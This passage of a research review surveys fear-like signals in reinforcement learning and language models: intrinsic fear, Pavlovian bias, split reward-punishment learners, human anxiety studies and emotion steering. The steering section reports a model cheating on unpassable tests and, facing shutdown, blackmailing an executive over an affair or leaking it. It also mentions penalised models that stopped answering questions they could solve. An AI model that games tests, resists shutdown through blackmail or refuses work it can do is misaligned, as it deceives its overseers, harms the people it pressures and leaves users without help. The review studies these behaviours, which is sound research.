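Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) proposed an early design, first posted in 2016, to address forgetting. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, they point out that a large penalty does not permanently keep a DQN agent away from a disaster. DQN trains its network on stored experience. Once the agent has learned to avoid the disaster, records of it become a tiny share of that experience or drop out altogether. The network's estimates for the dangerous states can then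 drift upwards, and the agent repeats the mistake. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table does not have this problem, because training on one state leaves the entries for other states unchanged.

Lipton and colleagues showed this with a simple game in which a player moves left or right on a hill that rises to the right. Each step earns a reward equal to the player's height, but going over the top edge is fatal. DQN quickly learned to turn back before the edge, but with more training it ended up always moving right, which took the player over it.

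Their solution adds a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program adds the states that led up to it to a danger list, and it keeps other states in a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists, so dangerous states never become rare in its training data. The agent then updates its value estimates towards

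r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where λ, the fear factor, sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 40, as in the hill game, a state with a 10% chance of imminent catastrophe has a penalty of 4.

All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs of the hill game. Training DQN more often on its recorded catastrophes did not help, so keeping them in the training data was not enough. The warning also had to come early. When Lipton and colleagues used a short fear radius for balancing a pole on a cart, the fear model sometimes warned the agent only in the last five moves, too late for it to recover, so they settled on a radius of 20.

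They also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model raised the score in all three, but in Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as it did without the model. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ordinary DQN scored nothing in several thousand episodes because its random moves never got the chicken across. The agent with the fear model learned to cross because the penalty for being close to traffic gave it something to learn from before it had earned any reward.

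Lipton and colleagues proved that this fear lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is in a danger state at most a fraction ε of the time. If ε is 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 with λ at 0.5, as in the Atari games, but could be as much as 0.4 with λ at 40. A second theorem shows that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the model trains on more examples.

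The guarantee is weak for tasks in which the best policy stays close to danger. In the cliff-walking example, almost all of the shortest path is one step from a fall, so ε is close to 1. A strong fear signal could make the agent take the detour permanently, even after it had stopped slipping.

### Fear as a bias towards withdrawal

Intrinsic fear changes the values the agent learns. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues instead add fear when the agent chooses an action. Their agent has two learners. The instrumental learner is an ordinary Q-learner that estimates the value of each action from all rewards and punishments. The Pavlovian learner, named after Pavlov's experiments on animals that came to expect food after a sound, estimates only how much punishment to expect in each state:

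V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

Here α is the learning rate and p is the size of the punishment, which is 0 when the agent receives a reward or nothing. The agent scores actions that withdraw from danger as

(1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s)

and all other actions as (1 − ω)Q(s, a). It then uses softmax choice, so it usually picks the action with the highest score. The weight ω runs from 0, for no fear, to 1, when fear alone decides.

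Suppose a robot values going through a doorway at 0.6 and backing away at 0.2, and expects a punishment of 0.5 there. With ω at 0.1, going through scores 0.54 and backing away scores 0.23. With ω at 0.5, going through scores 0.30 and backing away scores 0.35, so the robot is more likely to back away. Backing away scores higher once ω exceeds about 0.44, even though the robot still estimates that going through is worth more.

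Mahajan and colleagues tested this agent in a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of 0.1 for entering certain squares. One move in ten went sideways. They measured total pain and total steps over 1,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs. With ω fixed at 0.5, the agent accumulated less pain but took more steps than it did without fear. With ω at 0.9, it did badly on both measures. It had so little drive towards the goal that its episodes were long, and the extra steps brought more accidental pain.

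They then let ω vary with uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average Ω of the size of its temporal-difference errors, ignoring their sign, and sets

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

With κ at 6.5, fear alone determines the agent's behaviour when the average error reaches about 0.15. As the agent learns what to expect, its errors shrink and fear has less influence. This agent was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because the sideways moves kept causing errors.

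The comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent. Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best settings of the flexible rule in each environment but compared it with just three fixed weights in this grid. They therefore claim only that some settings ease the trade-off between safety and speed. All the agents with fear also had an advantage over the one without it, because they had already learned how to withdraw by training in the same environment with punishments and no rewards. Mahajan and colleagues treat this earlier training as a stand-in for evolution, but a robot would still need some way to acquire that knowledge.

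### When fear hides a reward

Constant fear can prevent learning, as Mahajan and colleagues showed with a T-shaped maze. The left arm had a reward of 0.1. The right arm had a reward of 1, but the agent lost at least 0.5 crossing painful squares to reach it. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. As the researchers raised the fixed ω, the agent visited the right arm less, and the value of the larger reward spread less far back along the path.

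The agent lost little by this, because the two arms were worth nearly the same. But an agent that seldom crosses the painful squares could miss a much larger reward in the same way. This resembles the hot stove effect, except that the designer's fixed bias causes the avoidance, without needing an unlucky result to start it.

In another maze, three routes to the goal had different amounts of pain. Raising the fixed ω made the agent safer until ω reached about 0.7. Above that, the agent could accumulate more pain and take more steps. At 0.9, it spent more time on the longest route, which was painless, and tried to stay on safe squares while searching for the goal. Mahajan and colleagues suggest this as a model of anxious behaviour that has become harmful.

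They note that a single learner with a higher sensitivity to punishment might behave in much the same way, and they do not argue that a separate fear system is necessary. They favour a separate system partly because researchers know more about the brain circuits involved in Pavlovian fear than about any that scale punishments up or down.

### The virtual-reality test

Mahajan and colleagues looked for the flexible form of fear in 28 volunteers. In virtual reality, each person saw a jellyfish and had to either touch it or pull their hand away, and could then get a painful electric shock. One colour of jellyfish was safer to touch and another was safer to avoid, and the right choice prevented a shock 80% of the time. For two other colours, the chance of a shock during the first half of the experiment was 50% whatever the person did. In the second half, the right choice prevented a shock 80%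 of the time for these colours too.

The volunteers received 89 shocks on average in 240 trials. Random choices would have led to about 120, and perfect choices to about 66. If fear grows with uncertainty, the volunteers should have been more inclined to withdraw in the first half. But direct measures of their choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures could not separate withdrawals made out of fear from those tried at random.

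The support comes from comparing mathematical models of the choices. A model in which fear varied with uncertainty fitted the choices better than one with constant fear. But the largest improvement came from adding a fixed preference for one of the two actions, which for most people was touching the jellyfish.

Uncertainty only decreased during the experiment, so anything else that faded over time, such as nervousness about the equipment, could also produce a similar pattern. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that became less predictable. They recorded skin conductance, a possible bodily measure of fear, but the volunteers' movements made the data unusable.

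### Separate learners for reward and punishment

MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in 2017, trains one learner on only the positive rewards and another on only the negative ones. If an action brings a punishment of 1 followed by a reward of 10, an ordinary agent without discounting learns a value of 9, the same value it would learn for a reward of 9 with no punishment. A split agent stores 10 and −1, and the −1 stays the same even if the reward rises to 1,000. Mahajan and Seymour argue that this protects the agent, because no later reward can overwrite its memory of the punishment.

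The memory fades, though, if the agent repeats the action without being punished, because each attempt moves the punishment learner's estimate back towards 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the estimate takes seven such attempts. If the agent avoids the action, the estimate stays the same.

A separate memory also doesn't always decide what the agent does. In the model of Mahajan and colleagues, the robot at the doorway backs away when ω is 0.5 and going through is worth 0.6. If it learned that going through was worth 10, that action would score 5, and the reward would outweigh the unchanged fear, which would still give backing away a score of 0.35.

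MaxPain's punishment learner also detects danger from further away than an ordinary Q-learner does, because it updates its estimates using the worst next action instead of the best. In the three-square corridor with a penalty of 1 at the bottom end, Q-learning gave the step into the bottom square a value of 0. With the worst next action and γ at 0.9, that step has a value of −0.9 and the step from the top square to the middle one has a value of −0.81, so the agent can detect the danger from two squares away. MaxPain's reward learner still uses the best next action, so its reward estimates do not become pessimistic.

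Later versions of MaxPain use neural networks. Mahajan and Seymour describe experiments in which a small wheeled robot learned to navigate mazes, and learning early to avoid pain helped it reach its goal later. However, *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), which presents a rival method with separate streams, reports that MaxPain did poorly at learning to play a game.

Wang and Uchibe (2026) argue in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* that the two learners in these designs develop too independently. In their version, the goal-seeking policy takes the probability that the pain-avoiding policy gives each action and multiplies it by exp(ηQ⁺), where Q⁺ is the action's estimated reward and η sets its influence. If the pain-avoiding policy gives a doorway 1% and waiting 99%, and η is 1, the estimated reward for the doorway must be 4.6 higher than for waiting before the agent is equally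 likely to choose either.

Early in training, that 1% may be a mistake. Wang and Uchibe found that overconfident probabilities could suppress learning about the alternatives, so they mix the probabilities with an even choice between actions. If the even choice makes up 10% of the mixture, the doorway's probability rises from 1% to 5.9% and the required difference falls to 2.8. They report safer and more stable learning than with DQN and an earlier MaxPain successor, and comparable success at the task, in grids and in simulated robot navigation.

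They also distinguish their approach from methods that set a limit on harm. Those methods are designed to prevent failures, while agents like MaxPain need failures to learn from. A separate punishment learner can make an agent safer after its first few crashes but does little to prevent those first crashes.

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) combine a Pavlovian bias with planning in simulated agents that search for a hidden target (*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*). The agents treat features of the radio signals at each place as cues for danger or useful information. They learned faster than standard agents and spent less time in areas of high uncertainty. Avoiding those areas helps if they are dangerous, but would be a drawback if one of them contained the target.

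### Asking for help instead of withdrawing

A fear signal can also make an agent hand over control. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, train several networks to predict what will happen next on the road. They define fear as

F = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty

where the predicted cost is the probability of a safety violation, and β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, a familiar junction with a 40% chance of a violation and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.25. An unfamiliar one with a 10% chance and an uncertainty of 0.7 scores 0.40. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, and the car learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person or another program.

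The threshold falls when the networks' recent predictions have been poor. Hu and colleagues call this prediction error "curiosity", but unlike a novelty bonus, it makes the car more cautious in unfamiliar situations. When the route changed during training, average fear and the number of takeovers rose. Takeovers then became less frequent as the car learned the new route.

Hu and colleagues also compared driving methods in 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic, which they altered to make other vehicles more dangerous:

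| Method | Successful trips | Collisions | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method (SAC) | 46.8% | 43.8% | 8.38 |
| Earlier method with a fear signal (FNI-RL) | 63.8% | 29.0% | 8.07 |
| Fear signal with expert takeover | 79.6% | 13.2% | 7.94 |

The car with expert takeover drove only 5% slower than the standard one, so it did not become safer by staying still. But it also learned from an expert during training, which may explain part of its advantage.

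Tests with a real wheeled robot allow a fairer comparison. The new method succeeded in all 80 trials, against 70 for a method that also learned from human corrections but had no fear signal. In one scenario, a moving obstacle cut across the robot's path. Fear at first led to a cautious response from the expert, usually an abrupt stop, but after several rounds of practice the robot found a better response, which was to go round behind the obstacle. Hu and colleagues warn that poor calibration could still cause late or unnecessary takeovers, and that takeovers can make early training more conservative.

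### A claimed likeness to anxiety disorder

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) compare their approach more directly with human fear. Their agent had to find a goal in a simulated street scene, where some positions ended the episode without any penalty. They wanted the agent to learn about the danger from examples, much as a child learns from a parent's warning. They trained a memory network on 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of an agent doing something else.

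The network then compared the agent's latest three views with these examples and gave a penalty if the resemblance to danger exceeded a threshold. With a low threshold, even a weak resemblance brought a penalty. Sanchez and colleagues liken this to generalised anxiety disorder, in which, on one theory, people learn to associate danger with irrelevant features of a situation. These are their results, averaged over five runs of 1,000 episodes, each lasting at most 150 steps:

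| Fear signal | Episode length | Reward from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 0 |
| Earlier design, using single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

The results do not support the comparison with an anxiety disorder. A person with such a disorder avoids things they could otherwise do, but none of these agents could do the task. Agents without the fear signal earned no reward, and those with it earned almost none, while an earlier method that started from a good policy earned 0.769. The experiment therefore can't show that a low threshold took away an ability.

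Sanchez and colleagues also expected the lowest threshold to produce the longest episodes and say that it generally did, but in their table the middle threshold has the longest average. The difference of six or seven steps is smaller than the standard deviation of either result. They have no human data to compare with the agents. The one clear likeness to people, that agents with a low threshold treat more situations as dangerous, follows from how the researchers defined the threshold.

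The earlier design gives better evidence of what a badly calibrated fear signal can do. It produced a penalty at every step, averaging about 0.5, whatever the agent did. Sanchez and colleagues recognise that this acted like a step cost. The signal was meant to keep the agent alive, but the agent could stop the penalty by entering the dangerous area and ending the episode. Its episodes became about half as long as they were without the fear signal.

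*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) also borrows a clinical label but uses it more carefully, stating that neither version of its agent represents actual clinical pain. The agent estimates the probability that it is in a state of "pain" and subtracts a multiple of that probability from its reward. In the "chronic" version, pain tends to persist and observations are weak evidence of whether it is still present. If the agent is 90% sure that it is in pain and then observes something harmless that is nine times as likely without pain, its estimate falls to 50%. If the observation is only 1.5 times as likely without pain, the estimate falls only to 86%, so most of the penalty remains after the cause has gone.

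### Models of anxious people and timid mice

Other researchers start from the behaviour of people or animals and look for a learning rule that reproduces it. Mahajan and Seymour review several such models. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw used pessimistic Q-learning in 2020 to explain why anxious people avoid situations far from any real threat. As in the corridor example, a learner that expects to handle danger badly gives low values even to places far from it. The model links this avoidance to a person's low confidence in their ability to cope, and does not assume that they overestimate the threat's harm.

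Gagne and Dayan used CVaR, a measure based on a choice's worst outcomes, to analyse people's decisions in a standard two-step choice task. They found that many people were highly risk-averse. In later work, they linked the same objective to extreme avoidance and suggested that worry and rumination may be a form of planning, in which a person mentally replays experiences between decisions and gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

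Shen and Dayan modelled mice exploring an unfamiliar object that might be dangerous. Some mice approached readily and others held back. In the model, this variation came from differences in the fraction of worst outcomes that a mouse considered and in its prior beliefs about the danger.

Greater risk aversion and a higher estimate of danger can have the same effect on behaviour. Suppose approaching an object is worth 1 to a mouse if the object is safe and −20 if it is not, and staying away is worth 0. If the mouse believes the risk is 2%, approaching has a positive CVaR only when the mouse averages over more than the worst 42% of outcomes. If it believes the risk is 4%, that threshold rises to 84%. A mouse may therefore stay away because it is more averse to risk or because it expects more danger, and we can't tell which from a single refusal.

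Wariness of new things can also come from low starting values, the reverse of the optimistic values that make an agent try every action. Mahajan and Seymour cite evidence linking this to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, a part of the mouse brain. But a single low starting value does not explain why mice approach a new object, retreat and approach again. Mahajan and Seymour describe a newer proposal in which an animal switches between several sets of values depending on how threatened it believes it is.

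Mahajan and Seymour say it is an open question whether an experiment could distinguish pessimism about future control from a focus on the worst outcomes. An experiment might do this by offering both the room with two buttons and the gamble between 5 and −20. A CVaR learner would refuse the gamble but enter the room, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner would do the reverse.

Mahajan and colleagues predict that people with anxiety or chronic pain would benefit most from treatment that teaches them to tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones, so that their fear decreases when a situation becomes predictable. They have not yet tested this in patients.

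These models describe animals, including people, and are not evidence about AI systems trained with penalties. The researchers added pessimism, a CVaR objective or a fear bias to a model because it helped reproduce behaviour they had observed. An agent that maximises its average return has none of these unless its designer adds them, however large its penalties are.

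## Whether penalised agents show fear-like narrowing

An agent that stands still under a penalty resembles a frightened animal in one respect. Fear-induced narrowing has several other parts, and an agent could have some of them without the rest. Five tests separate them:

| Test | What an experiment has to show |
|---|---|
| Fewer options | A penalty makes the agent try less, although trying more would raise its return |
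| Spreading caution | The agent avoids harmless situations that resemble dangerous ones |
| Lasting caution | The agent keeps avoiding something after the danger has gone |
| Momentary narrowing | A trained agent considers less while a threat is present and recovers when it passes |
| Intact ability | The agent solves fewer problems under threat, although it is still able to solve them |

An agent could pass all five tests without feeling anything. They also leave out cases where caution is the best policy, such as the car that crashes too often to be worth driving.

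### Fewer options and spreading caution

The penalised agents on the invisible path tried fewer options, although those with a good memory would have gained by searching. But a tiny reward for returning to familiar squares also cut exploration sharply. Nothing threatened those agents, so a drop in exploration is weak evidence of anything like fear. Penalties even increased exploration where agents could not avoid them without some other loss, as in the household tasks with a penalty for repeated observations.

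Some anxious avoidance in people may also have a simple explanation, which is that they give punishment more weight relative to reward. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser, 2023) tested 369 people, who each chose 200 times between two options. One option paid more often but sometimes played a scream mixed with a high-pitched sound. People who felt more anxious during the task chose that option less often and earned less. The association was weak, but it appeared again in a second sample of 629 people. A learning model explained it by the greater weight that more anxious people gave to the sound relative to the money, so they chose like agents with a larger event penalty. Because participants rated their anxiety only after the task, the experiment can't show whether anxiety caused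 the extra weight.

Penalised agents do better on the test of whether caution spreads. The island agent's caution spread to dry squares far from the water, and some language models stopped answering even questions they could get right. Mahajan and Seymour note that caution an agent starts with, for example through its initial values, may also overgeneralise when the context changes.

The island agent recovered once it had an input that made safe squares easier to recognise, so its problem was largely difficulty telling squares apart. Human fear, by contrast, can persist even when people know they are safe.

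### Caution that outlasts the danger

The hot stove effect can keep an agent cautious after the danger has gone. Suppose the designer changes the gamble so that it always gives a reward of 5, but only after the gambler's first loss has lowered its estimate of the gamble to −8.75. If the gambler never explores, it won't try the gamble again, so it won't discover the change.

*Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in people. The more someone avoids a situation, the fewer chances they have to learn that it is not as bad as they feared. For example, someone who fears embarrassment may end up housebound.

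How long the caution lasts depends heavily on how the agent explores. If the gambler picks a random action 10% of the time, it needs about 40 steps to learn that the gamble is now the better option. With softmax choice at a temperature of 1, the gambler takes about 17,000 steps on average just to try the gamble again.

These figures are predictions that the training experiments with penalties seldom tested. The penalty for falling stayed in place throughout the invisible-path runs. The larger language model that stopped answering for about 6,000 steps was still training on the questions that had made it stop. A proper test would remove the penalty, let the agent keep learning and count the steps until it recovered. An agent can't recover after its training ends, because it no longer learns, whereas an animal normally can recover.

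### Plans cut short after a loss

Fear might also narrow what someone considers before acting. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*. In their task, 46 volunteers used two buttons to move between six states and had to choose sequences of two to eight moves. Each move won or lost a fixed number of points. The largest win was 140 points and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Large wins sometimes came after the largest loss.

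People tended to stop planning along a branch when they came to a large loss, which Huys and colleagues call pruning. In their model, k is the probability of looking no further after such a loss. A path that loses 70 and then wins 140 therefore seems to be worth

−70 + (1 − k) × 140

The path is really worth 70. With k at 0.5 it seems to be worth 0, so the person would prefer a path worth only 20.

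Dislike of losses alone would not explain this choice. The volunteers weighted the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest win, so the path would still seem worth 140 − 98 = 42. Huys and colleagues found evidence of pruning even after allowing for this dislike. Of the 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than elsewhere.

In the group with losses of 140, an equally good route always avoided the loss, so people lost no points by pruning. In the other two groups they did lose points by pruning, but they pruned about as much. They could take a loss of 70 when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the win that followed. This result nearly passes the test of intact ability, though the longer sequence was also harder to plan.

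The link between pruning and fear is weak. People with more symptoms of mild depression pruned more, but those who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, did not. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) later tested 30 depressed people and 31 healthy ones. Both groups pruned, with no difference between them, and the amount of pruning was not related to anxiety or depression scores. The study used only the loss of 140, and in the original design pruning never led to worse results at that loss, so depressed people might still differ when pruning leads to worse results.

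An artificial planner can prune without anything like fear. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a simulated planner that explores a branch only if doing so might change its choice. A large punishment lowers a branch's estimated value so much that whatever follows is unlikely to make it the best option. The planner pruned more often as the punishment grew and less often when it could examine more branches. Pruning this way is a sensible use of limited memory. The people in the experiment by Huys and colleagues seem to have pruned more reflexively, since they did it just as much when it lost them points.

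A basic Q-learning agent only compares stored values, so it has no plans to cut short, but a language model that reasons before it answers can cut its reasoning short. The model trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers sometimes wrote that it was stuck on puzzles that the unpenalised model almost always solved. It had learned to stop reasoning, but no loss within the puzzle triggered this, whereas the volunteers stopped planning in response to a loss.

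### A threat that is present now

Researchers can turn a threat on and off in people to see what changes. Mkrtchian and colleagues tested 58 healthy people and 43 with mood or anxiety disorders. Participants had to learn whether to respond or hold back for each of four patterns, either to win points or to avoid losing them. A red screen during some blocks of trials meant that they might get an electric shock whatever they did, while a blue screen during others meant that they were safe. Only four shocks came in 480 trials.

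A model of the participants' choices included a bias towards holding back when a pattern had led to losses. Participants with disorders relied on this bias more, particularly under threat of shock. They were less accurate overall, but the threat did not measurably widen the gap in accuracy. The bias therefore fits momentary narrowing, though there is less sign that the narrowing harmed performance.

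An ordinary penalised agent may have nothing comparable to turn on and off, because its policy can run without the penalty once training ends. It may slow down near a cliff, but the cliff matters to its route, whereas the shocks had no bearing on which response was correct.

A fair comparison would give a trained agent a task and an unrelated cue for a penalty it can't influence. An agent that maximises its return has no reason to respond to the cue, since no action would change the penalty. If the cue made the trained agent consider fewer options, and it recovered when the cue disappeared, that would be good evidence of momentary narrowing. None of the earlier training experiments included such a test.

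Agents with a separate fear signal, such as the car that hands control to an expert, come closer to showing fear-like narrowing. But designers built these signals to rise and fall during a task, so we can learn little from them about what penalties alone produce.

### Anxious prompts and emotional wording

Researchers can present a language model with something threatening by changing its prompt. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write about something that made it feel sad and anxious, something that made it feel happy and relaxed, or a plain fact. The model then answered a questionnaire with this text still in its prompt. Its answers were more anxious after the anxious text and less anxious after the happy text.

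The model then chose ten times between two slot machines. It explored more after the anxious text than after the happy text, made less use of what it had learned and earned less. Each machine's average payoff stayed the same throughout a game and single payoffs varied little around it, so the model had little to gain from long exploration. The extra exploration is the opposite of trying fewer options, though it resembles the erratic choices of threatened people in the virtual reality test with four doors.

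The happy text may have helped more than the anxious text hurt. Coda-Forno and colleagues report no significant difference in earnings between the anxious and neutral texts, but they give a p-value of 0.003, which would normally count as significant. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than today's models.

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) reworded 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional tones without changing the quantities, then tested 18 models. Emotional wording typically lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of problem. Fearful wording lowered it by 5.2 points on average, disgusted wording by 6.4 and joyful wording by 1.9. In one problem, a man drives west for 5 hours and back east for 8. A small model gave the right distance from home with the original wording, but gave the total distance driven when the wording expressed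 disgust.

The models still had the ability to solve many of these problems. When Dokme and colleagues reworded the emotional versions in a neutral tone, the models solved 70% of the problems that the emotional wording had made them fail. Rewording a problem without adding emotion did not consistently lower their accuracy.

This fits the test of intact ability better than most of the penalty experiments, and removing the emotional wording worked much like removing a threat. But the emotion was part of the problem's text and may just have distracted the models. In four smaller models, distraction from the important numbers accounted for 30% of failures on the emotional versions, compared with 4.5% on the originals. Unpleasant physical descriptions with no emotional words also lowered accuracy, by about 3.5 points. The effect is not specific to fear, and it was small in the strongest models.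 GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems fell from 97.0% to 95.8%.

### Emotion-like representations

Other researchers use a method called steering, which changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for frightening and neutral material, treat the difference as a "fear" direction, and add some of it to the activations while the model works.

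Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered towards it. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating.

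In one unsteered run, the "desperate" direction became more active as tests kept failing and less active once a cheat passed them. An ordinary penalised agent may lack a signal that changes this way during a task. But desperation led the model to a trick it might otherwise have rejected, rather than making it consider fewer options. The tasks also had no honest solution, so they can't show whether desperation harms ordinary problem solving.

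Nervousness seemed to hold the model back, as fear can. In a different test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Steering the model away from "nervous" made it more likely to blackmail him, with fewer moral reservations. Strong anger disrupted its planning, and it told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage.

These directions behaved similarly before and after the model's later training as an assistant, so they probably come mainly from the human writing it first learned from, and penalties need not have created them. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in the network's activity, although the model can use earlier text. They stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

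Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a model along a fear direction as it assessed photographs of 65 buildings taken after earthquakes. Of these buildings, 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model called 10 unsafe, all correctly. With the fear direction added, it called 38 unsafe, 28 of them correctly. With the fear direction subtracted, it called none unsafe. Steering with happiness or with a random direction of the same size had no significant effect.

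To separate caution from accuracy, Zhou used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged, F is the share of safe buildings that it flagged, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling the two kinds of building apart, and a lower c means it calls a building unsafe on less evidence. Fear lowered c from 1.35 to −0.16, so the model called buildings unsafe on much less evidence. It also lowered d′ from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model was somewhat worse at telling them apart from safe ones.

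The model's overall score improved because it had been calling far too few buildings unsafe, although the false alarms look like spreading caution. Adding fear only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the effect, so fear mostly changed what the model reported seeing. Zhou used a mild dose. In a separate emotion-recognition test, doses two and four times as large cut the model's accuracy from 61% to below 40%.

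Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied multi-step problem solving in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. They steered a small agent along three scales from −10 to 10: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (helpless to in control). The agent completed the most tasks at a valence of −3, an arousal of 3 and a dominance of 3, where success was 16%, 17% and 28% higher, respectively, than at the neutral setting. Success fell towards the extremes.

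Psychologists usually describe fear as unpleasant, highly aroused and low in control. Mild unpleasantness and mild arousal helped this agent, but low control hurt it. Workable plans were about 80% more common when dominance, the measure of control, was positive than when it was negative. Unpleasantness and low control also made the agent revise its plans more often, whereas fear-induced narrowing should make it revise them less.

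The experiment varied the scales one at a time, so it did not test all three parts of fear together. Strong steering can also damage a network regardless of what the steered direction represents, and Zhou's stronger steering may have done this. In a check on logic problems, steering random features changed performance 71% less than steering the emotional ones, so the features' emotional meaning probably accounts for some of the effect.

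### An argument about suffering and advanced minds

The evidence on narrowing bears on a larger argument, which runs as follows:

1. Heavy penalties narrow exploration.
2. Narrow exploration in training limits an agent's later flexibility.
3. Engineering cannot remove this effect.
4. Heavy penalties resemble suffering.
5. Motivation that resembles suffering would therefore serve advanced minds poorly.

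If the argument worked, it would be reassuring, because developers would have a practical reason to avoid building systems that suffer.

Penalties sometimes widen exploration, which is the best objection to the idea that they narrow an agent's behaviour. A language model trained only on its wrong answers kept more variety than one trained only on its right ones. But many real tasks offer an easy way out that this training did not. A robot can stand still, and a deployed model can decline to answer. It is reasonable to expect penalties to narrow the behaviour of agents with such an option, and the invisible path example showed that the penalty need not be heavy.

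An agent can learn from other people's records instead of discovering everything for itself, but only if someone has already found the solution. Language models learn a great deal from human writing before any penalty applies, and the models that stopped answering had retained the answers. The invisible-path agents had no record of success to learn from.

Even if narrow training limits flexibility, penalties are not the only cause. Training a language model only on its correct answers reduced the share of problems it could solve when given many tries, whereas training only on its wrong answers did not. To test directly whether penalties reduce flexibility, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with penalties and one without, then give both a new task without penalties.

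The premise about the limits of engineering is the weakest as stated. With a novelty bonus, the best agents on the invisible path reached the goal almost as often with the penalty as without it. Language models that had to answer every question and report their confidence did not stop answering.

A defender can reply that these methods have drawbacks. The agents with a bonus kept falling, which a real robot might not survive. Mahajan and Seymour point out that rewarding an agent for staying where it has control makes it safer, but biases its experience towards predictable places and makes it less efficient. But any agent that must avoid harm while it learns may face this trade-off, whether or not its designer uses negative rewards.

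**Penalties and suffering.** Whether a reward is negative can be an arbitrary choice by the designer. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose measuring an agent's happiness by its temporal-difference error. Once an agent in an endless task has adjusted to a reward shift of b, this error becomes

(r + b) + γ[V(s′) + b/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + b/(1 − γ)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

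The added terms cancel, so under this definition an agent that loses 100 points at every step is no less happy than before, as long as it has learned to expect the loss.

One reply is that the definition may capture disappointment better than pain, since an expected toothache still hurts. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) also argues that even simple agents of this kind have very small but nonzero moral importance, partly because their training resembles reward and punishment learning in animal brains. That is a reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't establish that a heavily penalised agent suffers more than a lightly penalised one.

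Fear helps animals survive, and a moderate fear signal made some artificial agents safer. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider whether a superintelligent system might create subprograms that suffer because suffering helped them do their work. An advanced mind might therefore keep something like suffering for the same reason animals did.

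A defender can reply that the useful part of fear is information about danger, which a designer could supply in other ways. The pole-balancing agent has the same best policy with rewards as with penalties. But if both schemes work equally well, penalties don't impair the agent either, and negative rewards can even make a new agent explore more. Developers would then need moral reasons to avoid creating suffering, since performance would not require it.
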